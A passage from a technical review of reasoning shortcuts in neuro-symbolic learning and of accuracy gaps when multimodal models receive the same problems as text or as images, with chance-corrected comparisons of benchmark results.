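MNIST-EvenOdd uses all ten digits but only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. These are the following eight sums in both orders:

- **Even digits:** 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12.
- **Odd digits:** 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12.

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the task, treats such sums as equations. Each list has four equations for five unknown digits, too few to determine all of them.

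Every sum pairs a digit below 5 with a digit of 5 or more. A network can therefore read each small digit as too high and each large digit as too low by the same amount, and the errors cancel in the sum. With a shift of 1, it reads 0, 2 and 4 as 1, 3 and 5, and 6 and 8 as 5 and 7. With a shift of 5, it also reads every even digit as an odd one.

Marconato and colleagues count 49 shortcuts. This seems to be 7 × 7, the number of readings that fit if a network can also read a digit as 10. With only the digits 0 to 9, each list allows six shifts, including a shift of zero, so 36 readings fit and 35 of them are shortcuts.

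Semantic Loss shows the problem most clearly because it got 97% of familiar sums right but only 1% of digits. The other two systems got only about 70% of familiar sums right, so they had not found a way of reading the digits that fitted all the training pairs. Their scores on new pairs are still close to what a shortcut would produce. If a shortcut shifts the even and odd digits by different nonzero amounts, only 8 of the 84 new pairs (9.5%) give the right sum.

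### Counting shortcuts before training

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) collected these and other tasks into rsbench, a set of programs for generating data and measuring how well systems learn their symbols. They write that shortcuts leave in-distribution performance intact and do most harm on out-of-distribution data. The first claim is true by definition for a shortcut that fits all the training answers. The 70% scores on MNIST-EvenOdd show that a system can also misread the digits without performing well on in-distribution data.

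rsbench includes a tool that counts the readings that fit a task before anyone trains a network. For the rule "all three bits are 1", it finds six, because the three bits can swap places in 3 × 2 × 1 ways without affecting the answer. For the rule "an odd number of the three bits are 1", it finds 24, because a network can also flip any two bits. Both counts include the correct reading and assume that the training data contain every combination. In these cases, more examples of the same kind can't remove the shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies how much computation it takes to find out whether a given set of rules allows any.

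### Pedestrians and red lights

Shortcuts also occur with more complex pictures. In the driving task BDD-OIA, a system receives a dashcam picture and decides which actions are safe. Its symbols are 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian". One rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A system that reads pedestrians as red lights will still stop, so its error doesn't affect the answer.

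The error becomes dangerous if the rule changes. Suppose developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. The network would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and infer that the ambulance could drive on.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested an emergency rule of this kind on SDD-OIA, a version with computer-generated traffic scenes. They scored the systems with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

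| System | Actions, usual rule | Concepts | Actions, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network based on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The scores of the two neuro-symbolic systems fell less than the ordinary network's, but the CLIP-based network did best under the emergency rule. This doesn't show that it understood the scenes better. Neither it nor the ordinary network has an explicit rule that researchers could replace, so their scores probably depend partly on how often the original and emergency rules lead to the same action. Their concept scores are also less certain, because the researchers had to estimate the concepts from values inside the networks.

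Kand-Logic, another rsbench task, shows how a network can confuse colour with shape. Each picture contains three objects, each a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or yellow, and the system must decide whether several pictures share a pattern. For example, all the objects in each picture might have the same colour, or all might have different shapes. The rule treats colours and shapes alike. Marconato and colleagues found one shortcut in which the network read every red object as a square, every blue one as a circle and every yellow one as a triangle, yet always answered correctly.

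### One labelled picture per symbol

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves. In October 2025, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a method that needs very few labels:

1. People label one image for each symbol, such as one 0 and one 1.
2. The network turns each labelled image into a list of numbers, called a prototype. If a symbol has several labelled images, the method averages their lists.
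3. The network turns a new image into a list in the same way and measures its squared distance from every prototype.
4. Softmax turns these distances into probabilities, with the nearest prototype getting the highest. Squared distances of 1 and 2, for example, give 73% and 27%.
5. The fixed rule works out the answer, and training adjusts the network as before.

A few labelled digits may have little influence on how an ordinary network classifies thousands of unlabelled ones. A network that classifies every digit by its similarity to labelled images is unlikely to mistake an unlabelled 3 for another digit if it looks like the labelled 3.

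The table gives F1 scores for the concepts. In the middle column, the network trained first on the labelled images, without prototypes. For the digits and Kand-Logic, this training included more than 150 altered copies of those images.

| Task and system | No concept labels | Labels without prototypes | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
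| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, ten labelled images were enough to recover almost all the digits, and the prototypes clearly improved results beyond what the labels achieved alone. On Kand-Logic, most of the improvement came from the labels, because its objects look very similar from picture to picture and a few examples cover most of the variation. DeepProbLog's score on Kand-Logic fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept was unlabelled, and to 0.42 when two were.

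The method helped much less with real driving scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 pictures with 21 concepts each, or 2,646 yes-or-no labels, but the score rose only to 0.16. DeepProbLog scored 0.39 on BDD-OIA without any concept labels in 2023 tests by Marconato and colleagues. The networks or the scoring must have differed, but 0.16 is low by either standard.

### Why two labelled digits weren't enough

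In theory, MNIST-EvenOdd needs only two labels, one for an even digit and one for an odd digit. Once a network classifies one even digit correctly, the shift for all the even digits must be zero, and the same is true of the odd digits.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested an earlier remedy, which is to label every 4 and 9 in the training set. This would take 3,360 labels for the 6,720 training pairs in the 2024 tests. Even with these labels, the concept score was only 0.01 for DeepProbLog, 0.12 for Logic Tensor Networks and 0.22 for Semantic Loss. A network would score about 0.22 if it read the two labelled digits correctly and the other eight wrong. Given its lower score, DeepProbLog seems to have misread even the labelled digits.

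Even when the shortcuts are removed in theory, training may not find the correct reading. It can get stuck where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Semantic Loss can also learn the right sums without the right digits. One additional loss term rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often, and another rewards it for being able to redraw the images from its symbols. Adding both terms raised the score to 0.98 for DeepProbLog and 0.95 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 0.35 for Semantic Loss.

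A second task can replace some of the labels. If a system has to give both the sum and the product of two digits, its reading of the digits must fit both. In the earlier example with 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, this would reduce the 16 possible readings to four, because the network could still swap 0 with 3 or 1 with 2. Marconato and colleagues tested this approach on another small set of pairs. All three systems had concept scores close to zero after training on sums alone, and at least 0.98 after training on both.

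### New pairs of digits don't have a new look

The tests on MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd change which digits appear together. The digits come from the same collection of handwriting as in training, so these changes are closer to rule changes than to appearance changes. The emergency test in SDD-OIA changes the traffic rule. None of these tests covers digits or scenes that look different from those in training.

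An appearance change would keep the 16 familiar pairs but draw the digits with thicker lines, in colour or in a printed font. A built-in rule does not help if the network misreads a thick 3 as an 8. Prototypes might not help either, because a thick 3 could be closer to the prototype of an 8 than to that of a thin 3.

The two kinds of test find different faults. A network that reads every 0 as 5 and every 6 as 1, however they are drawn, would pass any appearance test on the pair 0 and 6. A network that reads all thin digits correctly would do well on new pairs but could still fail on thick digits. The theory of shortcuts also separates these faults. When Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts, they assume that the network reads all drawings of a digit the same way.

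### Checking the symbols

A correct final answer doesn't show that the network read the symbols correctly. Nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 10, so a network can get that sum right while misreading both digits. Comparing the digits it read with the true ones reveals such errors, and researchers can do this with familiar pictures before testing the system on new combinations. For Semantic Loss on MNIST-EvenOdd, one labelled image of each digit would probably have been enough to show that something was wrong.

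The same check helps explain why a network fails when the drawings look different. If thick lines lower DeepProbLog's accuracy, its addition can't be the cause, and researchers can look at the misread digits to see which drawings lead to errors. Euler Net has no such symbols, so researchers would first have to train a classifier to recover the relation between the circles from the encoder's output.

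Without digit labels, disagreement between networks can serve as a warning. The BEARS method by Marconato and colleagues trains several networks to fit the same sums while encouraging them to classify the digits differently. When their classifications conflict, the combined system becomes less confident. On familiar MNIST-EvenOdd pairs, this reduced the average gap between DeepProbLog's confidence in its digit predictions and their accuracy from 0.81 to 0.25, but digit accuracy rose only from 1% to 5%. Conformal prediction sets also express uncertainty, but about the final answer.

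## Large multimodal models given the same problem in different forms

Large multimodal models accept both text and images and are trained on enormous collections of both. They can attempt a syllogism or a matrix puzzle without special training. The form of a problem still affects how well they solve it, though much less for the strongest models tested in 2026 than for earlier ones. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, answered 82.0% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly as text, but 77.8% when it received the same text as an image.

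### Comparing forms instead of distributions

Researchers know how every training picture for Euler Net was made, so they can test it on pictures that look different. With most large models, outsiders don't know whether the training data included circles with thick lines, or even the test questions, so they can't calculate a generalisation gap.

Researchers give large multimodal models the same problem in two or more forms and compare the results. If a model solves a problem as text but not as a picture, it can do the reasoning, and something about the picture causes the failure.

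The comparison is fair only if both forms contain all the necessary information. It should also be made problem by problem, since a model that scores 80% on both forms could still solve up to 40% of the problems in only one form. As with the smaller networks, a gap between the forms doesn't by itself show whether the model misread the input or reasoned badly.

### The same words as text and as an image

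Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, separated these two causes in November 2026. They took 500 maths problems and turned each one into an image of black text on a white background. Each model then worked in three ways:

- from the original text;
- from the image;
- from its own transcription of the image, which it received as text.

The gap between text and image then has two parts:

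text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

The first bracket is the accuracy the model loses by misreading the image, and the second is what it loses by working directly from the image. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 75.5% from text, 76.4% from its transcriptions and 70.9% from images. It lost nothing to misreading, so the whole gap between text and images comes from the second bracket. Three other small models showed much the same pattern, and the average gap was 7.2 points.

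Lau and colleagues also point out that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to problems shown as images came with a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly, so most of its errors would fall among those problems even if misreading did a lot of harm. The model failed 11 of the 16 problems it transcribed incorrectly (69%), compared with 27% of those it transcribed correctly.

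The transcription test shows that a model can read the image when that is its only task. It may read less carefully while also solving the problem, or it may benefit from having the problem written out. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) suggests that models also do worse on problems given as images because they write much shorter solutions and skip intermediate steps. Lau and colleagues found that solution length didn't explain the gap in their tests, so the cause may differ between models.

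The gap is smaller in larger models, but it grows with the difficulty of the questions:

| Model | Maths, text | Maths, image | Science, text | Science, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

This comparison doesn't include transcriptions, so misread formulas could account for some of the loss on the science questions.

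Training can narrow the gap between a model's accuracy on text and on images. Lau and colleagues collected problems that a model solved as text but failed as images, then trained it on the images. One version of this method raised InternVL3.5-1B's accuracy on images of maths problems from 37.3% to 43.9%, close to the 45.1% it had scored on text before the training. *Reading, Not Thinking* also narrowed the gap by training models on images paired with the models' own solutions to the text versions.

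*TokenSwap* (2026) replaces individual words in a question with pictures of what they mean. Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.2 points lower on these questions, and the older InternVL2-8B scored 47.4 points lower. Controls with blank images and with pictures of the written words suggest that the mere presence of images doesn't explain the drops. But a picture can suggest several words, so a model may lose points by choosing the wrong one.

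### ConceptARC as digits and as pictures

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, such as removing the top and bottom objects. The solver must make the same change to a new grid. In the text version, each grid is a table of digits that stand for colours.

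The models had to state the rule in words and produce the final grid. The table gives the share of correct grids at medium reasoning effort, with and without the option of running Python code:

| Model | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |

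People solved 73.0% of the puzzles from pictures on their first attempt. The text scores were much higher than GPT-4's score of 25%, reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

The rules the models stated help explain their low scores on images. With images and Python, o3 found the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini found the rule for 23.5% and produced the correct grid for 5.8%. A grid counts as correct only if every cell is right, so a small reading error can make the whole grid wrong. A model that gets each cell right 99% of the time would complete a 100-cell grid without error only 37% of the time. The models also often misjudged the size of the grid. Python probably helped o3 by letting it analyse the image with software.

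Most of the loss therefore seems to come from reading the picture. But o3 also found the intended rule less often when given images. It found the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles from images, while with text it produced both an intended rule and a correct grid for about 55%. Misreading the example grids could explain this difference too.

With text, the models had the opposite problem. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle, but Claude listed the least frequent digits and chose the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so their order should not matter.

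The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because people saw pictures and had no digits to sort. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. Still, the results show that accuracy can overstate a model's grasp of the intended rules in one form of a problem and understate it in another.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

If models rely on the digits, replacing them with other symbols should lower their scores. Beger and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on two related sets of puzzles, writing "!" for 0, "?" for 1 and so on. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23.0% to 15.1% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

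Only the appearance of the text changes here, so misread images can't be the cause. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on such puzzles has adapted GPT-5.2 too closely to the usual digits. Another possibility is that the symbols are harder to process. Language models split text into short pieces called tokens, and a row of punctuation marks may split less regularly than a row of digits. Testing several other sets of symbols, including letters, would help separate these explanations.

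### Diagrams added to syllogisms

Euler diagrams help people with syllogisms. *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (Ando and Mineshima, 2026) tested whether the diagrams also help two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. For each of 285 syllogisms, the models had to decide whether the conclusion followed from the premises, contradicted them, or did neither.

Every version included the sentences. One version added set notation to each premise, another added a diagram of horizontal lines made of typed characters, and a third added an image of an Euler diagram.

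| Added to the sentences | Claude, all | Claude, "neither" | GPT-4o-mini, all | GPT-4o-mini, "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6% | 63.2% | 68.8% | 25.3% |
| Set notation | 84.6% | 62.1% | 71.2% | 27.4% |
| Line diagrams | 81.1% | 48.4% | 64.9% | 18.9% |
| Euler diagrams | 84.2% | 56.8% | 67.0% | 20.0% |

The diagrams gave no consistent benefit. Claude solved one problem fewer with Euler diagrams than with sentences alone. Ando and Mineshima also report that diagrams made Claude worse on problems where it is easy to reverse a statement by mistake, such as by reading "all A are B" as "all B are A". Its accuracy on these fell from 84.2% to 73.7% with Euler diagrams, but the percentages imply only 19 such problems, so it got just two more wrong.

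This design can't fully separate reading from reasoning, because a model can ignore the diagram and use the sentences. But both models did worst with the line diagrams, which are text, so poor image reading can't be the whole explanation.

The models may also have inferred too much from the diagrams. With Euler diagrams, Claude's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 100% on contradictions but fell on the "neither" problems, where the premises leave the question open. A drawing is more specific than a statement such as "some A are B", so a model that takes the drawing literally will tend to infer a definite relation that the premises don't establish.

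Newer models may barely need diagrams, since GPT-5 handled nearly all 256 forms of syllogism correctly as text. Showing them the diagram without the sentences would better test whether they can use it.

*The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026) tests models on knots presented either as drawings or as codes that describe how the strands cross. In one task, the models had to decide whether two knots had the same code. More thinking time raised GPT-5's accuracy by 51 points with codes, but only from 63% to 75% with drawings. Text isn't always the easier form, however, since Claude solved about 90% of the problems from drawings but was at chance with codes.

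### Ten versions of the same question

Comparing two forms can miss failures that appear only in a third. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses programs to generate ten versions of each of 501 maths questions. Average accuracy is the share of all 5,010 versions that a model answers correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the share of the 501 questions that it answers correctly in all ten versions.

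| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% |

If Claude had an independent 64.8% chance of solving each version, its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it gets right in all ten versions, would be only 1.3%. If it solved either every version of a question or none, its worst-case accuracy would be 64.8%. Its actual worst-case accuracy lies between these two figures. Judging by the scores, Claude got some versions right and others wrong for about a third of the questions or more.

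Random variation explains little of this, at least for GPT-4o, which gave the same answer 94.1% of the time when given the same version again. In one question, the model had to decide from a graph whether the function |x − a| has a sharp corner at x = 0. GPT-4o wrongly placed the corner at x = 0 in seven of eight versions where the graph was shifted to one side.

Zou and colleagues examined Claude's failed solutions to 169 questions and attributed 33.1% of the errors to misreading the figure, 26.6% to reasoning and 18.9% to calculation. But most of the changes between versions of a question affect numbers, functions or shapes, which can also change the correct answer, so the overall scores don't measure sensitivity to appearance alone.

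### Matching objects or relations

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, October 2026) presents a cleaner test of appearance. A model sees two example images that share a made-up name and a pattern, such as small, large, small, and then chooses which of two new images has the same name. One new image has the same pattern but new objects, while the other has objects from the examples in a different pattern. The instructions don't specify whether to match the objects or the pattern, so the test measures a preference.

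GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the pattern every time. Two smaller models usually chose the familiar objects, but they chose the pattern much more often when the researchers asked them to think step by step. GPT-5.4-mini went from choosing the pattern in 32% of trials to 83%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 43% to almost 100%.

The researchers also varied the colour and size of each object at random. With the strongest variation, Gemini 3.1 Flash chose the pattern in 86% of trials instead of 99%, and Gemma 4 26B in 92% instead of 100%. Variation this strong could make a small object look medium-sized, which would change the pattern itself. When the researchers kept every object within its size category, the rate for Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model, still fell from 78% to 69%. With only 120 trials per condition, some of that drop could be due to chance.

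The perfect scores also depended on the kind of relation. In another version, the two examples shared only their number of objects. For instance, the model saw three red squares and three blue triangles, and had to choose between three green circles and five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching number in 99.0% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.0% and GPT-5.4 in 82.5%.

These choices don't show whether the models miscounted or preferred the familiar objects. The examples had only two to five objects, which makes miscounting less likely. Asking the models to count the objects in each image would help distinguish the two explanations.

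The researchers examined the internals of the open models and found that early layers tend to group the images by their objects and, in the more capable models, later layers group them by pattern. In Gemma 4 26B, they switched off three attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of the input, and the model chose the pattern only 50% of the time, which is chance level. With the heads still off, it chose the pattern every time when it reasoned step by step. It could therefore still read the objects, and the written reasoning gave it another way to compare them.

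### Simulated misreading in text

Another way to separate reading a diagram from reasoning about it is to remove the images and simulate the errors a model might make in reading them. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) does this with a text version of I-RAVEN, the matrix puzzles with corrected answer choices. Each panel is a list of numbers, and each row has ten panels instead of three.

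The test adds two kinds of difficulty. The first is irrelevant attributes with random values, which act like a distracting background. The second is uncertain values, which replace an exact number with several possible ones and their probabilities. In the hardest version, the correct value has a probability of 51%.

| Version of the puzzles | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, nothing irrelevant | 81.0% | 82.8% |
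| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Uncertain values (51%) | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

Each difficulty alone lowered accuracy moderately, but together they brought both models close to the chance level of 12.5%. The puzzles contain no images, so errors in reading images can't explain the drop. The drop also seems larger than it needs to be, because the correct value is always the most likely one, and a solver could recover the exact numbers by choosing it each time.

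It is less clear which part of the reasoning failed. Adding irrelevant attributes to puzzles with uncertain values barely changed R1's accuracy on attributes with an arithmetic rule, from 46.4% to 45.3%, but lowered its accuracy on whole puzzles by 40 points, so worse arithmetic can't explain most of the drop. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the longer, more complex prompts may be one cause.

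Both models date from early 2025 and did clearly better than earlier models on puzzles without uncertainty. On the ones of these puzzles with the widest range of values, o3-mini got 60.8% of the arithmetic attributes right, compared with 8.4% for GPT-4.

### What the 2026 models can and can't do

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested more recent models on 1,391 visual puzzles of five types. Each type comes in two styles, abstract shapes and realistic objects.

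| | Abstract shapes | Realistic objects |
|---|---|---|
| 17 older or smaller models, average | 26.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| People | 90.3% | 97.7% |

The newest models do far better than the others, but the style of the images still seems to affect their scores. On puzzles about rotated figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.8% with abstract shapes and 35.1% with realistic objects, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.1% with abstract shapes and 80.4% with realistic objects. The two styles use different puzzles, so one set may be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse with realistic objects and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better.

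The failure therefore persists in large models, but its size depends on the task. For the strong models tested on images of text, the gap is now 2 to 10 points. On drawn puzzles, scores can still differ by tens of points between styles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released new models since these tests, so current gaps may be smaller.

To separate reading from reasoning, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked five models to describe each of 209 puzzles before solving it. Another model then judged the descriptions against versions that people had checked. The last column below follows from the published percentages:

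| Model | Correct descriptions | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62% | 69% | 23% (18 of 79) |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 91% | 13% (2 of 16) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 91% | 90% (27 of 30) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 85% | 88% | 88% (28 of 32) |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues emphasise that the strongest models still fail 9% to 12% of the puzzles they describe correctly, which suggests that some errors come from reasoning. The last column shows that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o rarely solved a puzzle after a faulty description, while the two newer models solved these puzzles just as often as those they described correctly. The newer models may have used details that they left out of their descriptions, or the judge may have been too strict. In either case, a faulty description from these models is poor evidence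 that they misread the picture.

*Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use what they have seen. Models were asked questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars. The right response was to list the possibilities or ask which car was meant, but all five models almost always named a single answer. GPT-5.4-mini never responded correctly at first, but did so 45.1% of the time when instructed to list the candidates, and 88.8% of the time when given marked images and a procedure of inspecting, judging and deciding. Marking the images without the procedure hardly helped, so seeing the cars was not the main problem. Some of the gain may have come from the procedure revealing what kind of answer counted as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 89.0% with only the instruction to list the candidates.

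Improvements are just as hard to attribute as failures. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, measured three abilities separately:

- **Vision:** the model answers correctly with the image but not with a black image in its place.
- **Connecting vision to reasoning:** it answers correctly both with the image and with a written description of it.
- **Reasoning:** it solves problems that consist only of text.

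Researchers tested three families of models at successive stages of training. Average scores on visual reasoning tests rose at every stage, but the models' vision and reasoning did not improve consistently.

Tools can compensate for some weaknesses without further training. In the VRIQ tests, o3 scored 55.8% on puzzles with realistic objects, but 82.7% when it could run code to crop, enlarge and rotate the images. On rotated figures, its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 91.8%. The gain with abstract shapes was smaller, from 33.8% to 50.4%. Code also lets a model calculate and gives it more time to work, so better reading of the images may explain only part of the improvement.

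## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to build a better test

When the inputs changed, accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points in one of the cases below and by 92 in another. Six of the nine networks scored 98% or more before the change and between 6% and 86% after it, so a high score on familiar inputs did not predict how far accuracy would fall. The cause of the fall is often uncertain, because only two of the experiments directly checked what the network had read from the diagrams.

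| Study and network | What changed | What stayed fixed | Chance level | Accuracy before → after | Reading tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, Euler Net on the grape task | Colour | Stripes, layout, rule | 50% | 100% → 75.0% | No |
| Wang and colleagues before, Dong and colleagues after; Euler Net on syllogisms | Sizes, positions, mix of relations | Colours, rule | Unknown | 99.5% → 56.0% | Only on familiar pictures |
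| Barrett and colleagues, WReN on extrapolation | Range of sizes and shades | Relations | 12.5% | 69.3% → 17.2% | Not for WReN |
| Tartaglini and colleagues, CLIP transformer trained on coloured shapes | Squiggles instead of coloured shapes | Rule for "same" | 50% | 100% → 50.0% | No, but they tested which features it compared |
| Puebla and Bowers, ResNet-50 on same-different | Drawing style (13 new ones) | Rule for "same" | 50% | 99.0% → 68.9% | Partly, in their earlier study |
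| Puebla and Bowers, OCRA on match-to-sample | Drawing style (13 new ones) | Rule for "same" | 50% | about 99% → 86.4% | No, only maps of influential pixels |
| Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half | Pairs of digits | Handwriting, addition | 11% for a random sum | 98% → 6% | Yes |
| Beger and colleagues, o3 on ConceptARC | Text to images | Puzzles | Near 0% | 77.1% → 5.6% | Partly, through the rules it stated |
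| Lau and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B on maths | Text to images | Wording | Not stated | 75.5% → 70.9% | Yes, through transcriptions |

Euler Net scored 99.5% on syllogisms in the original test by Wang and colleagues. The 99.8% that Dong and colleagues give is MXGNet's score.

DeepProbLog's test changed the rule by combining familiar digits in new ways. The other tests mainly changed appearance, though the random circles also introduced a new mix of relations, and some of the 13 styles depend on whether mirror images count as the same.

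### Why raw gaps mislead

The raw accuracy gaps for WReN on extrapolation (52.1 points) and ResNet-50 on new drawing styles (30.1 points) aren't directly comparable, because ResNet-50's accuracy had less room to drop. Guessing alone gives ResNet-50 50%, but gives WReN only 12.5%.

Suppose a network knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. If a guess is right with probability c, the network's accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives

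k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

This is the network's gain over guessing, as a share of the largest possible gain. For ResNet-50 on the new styles, it is (0.689 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 38%.

| | Raw gap | Corrected score before | Corrected score after | Corrected gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN on extrapolation | 52.1 points | 65% | 5% | 60 points | 8% |
| ResNet-50 on same-different | 30.1 points | 98% | 38% | 60 points | 39% |

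After the correction, the two gaps are almost equal, but WReN kept a much smaller share of its original ability because it started from a lower score. If researchers publish both accuracies and the chance level, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

The corrected score depends on the baseline, c. With the answers-only network's 14.1% as c, WReN's corrected score on extrapolation is 3.6% instead of 5.4%. GPT-5's 98.0% on syllogisms with simple symbols becomes 79% if c is 90.6%, the score for always answering "satisfiable".

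The formula also assumes that a network guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. DeepProbLog's 6% on new digit pairs is below the 11% expected from random sums, so its corrected score is negative. In a large enough test, a negative score is a sign of systematic error. Here the network misread certain digits the same way every time.

### How an average hides a style at chance

The CLIP transformer that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on coloured shapes scored 100% on photographs, 55.4% on characters and 50.0% on squiggles. After correction for chance, these scores become 100%, 11% and 0%. The average alone, 68.5% before correction and 37% after, could wrongly suggest that the network had a weak grasp of sameness on all three kinds of picture.

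ResNet-50's average of 68.9% over 13 styles is almost the same, but its scores vary across styles in a different way. It scored above 90% on only two styles, irregular polygons and polygons with a gap in the outline, so it averaged at most about 65% on the other 11.

Averages can also hide inconsistency within a single puzzle. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) presents a program that generates new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC. It was used to make 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", with ten test grids per puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids on average, ranging from 33.3% for counting to 83.3% for finding the centre. But every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

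This stricter score helps find rules that work only some of the time, but it also magnifies small error rates. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each grid would solve all ten only about 60% of the time.

### Four causes of failure

The table sorts the failures by cause. Several belong in more than one row.

| Cause | Good evidence | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on an irrelevant cue | CoPINet choosing the most common features in RAVEN; the CLIP transformer comparing colour and texture; ESBN matching whole images | Euler Net relying on colour; GPT-5.2 relying on the usual digits |
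| Values outside the trained range | Euler Net on random sizes and positions; WReN on extrapolation | Euler Net on new colours |
| Wrong symbols that still give right answers | DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss on handwritten digits | Systems that read traffic scenes |
| Training data that never showed the distinction | The CLIP transformer on mirror images; WReN on held-out shape colour; Euler Net on semicircles | Euler Net on full circles in the grape task |

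The causes overlap because gaps in the training data make the other causes possible. A network can keep relying on colour only if colour never conflicts with the intended rule in the training pictures. It can keep misreading digits only if the wrong digits still give the right sums in training. The practical goal is therefore to find the distinction missing from the training data, because it determines which examples to add.

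Tartaglini and colleagues could identify the cue because they used test items where the cue and the rule gave different answers. They kept the colours and textures familiar, so unfamiliar ones can't explain the errors.

The grape test used new colours, so its result has two possible explanations. Euler Net may have relied on the training colours as a cue, or it may have been unable to process colours it wasn't trained on. Training it on several colours unrelated to the answer would remove the cue. If it still failed on new colours, the second explanation would be more likely.

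We know the training range matters for extrapolation because Barrett and colleagues varied it. Their results don't show whether WReN misread the large sizes or had memorised sequences of small ones. Outsiders don't know what data o3 and other commercial models were trained on, so they can't confidently attribute these models' failures to any of the four causes.

### Change one feature, then several

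Drawing each problem twice, with only one feature changed, isolates the effect of that feature and also gives a more precise result. Suppose a network solves 900 of 1,000 problems with thin lines and 860 of 1,000 with thick ones:

- If the two sets contain different problems, the 95% confidence interval for the loss is 1.2 to 6.8 points.
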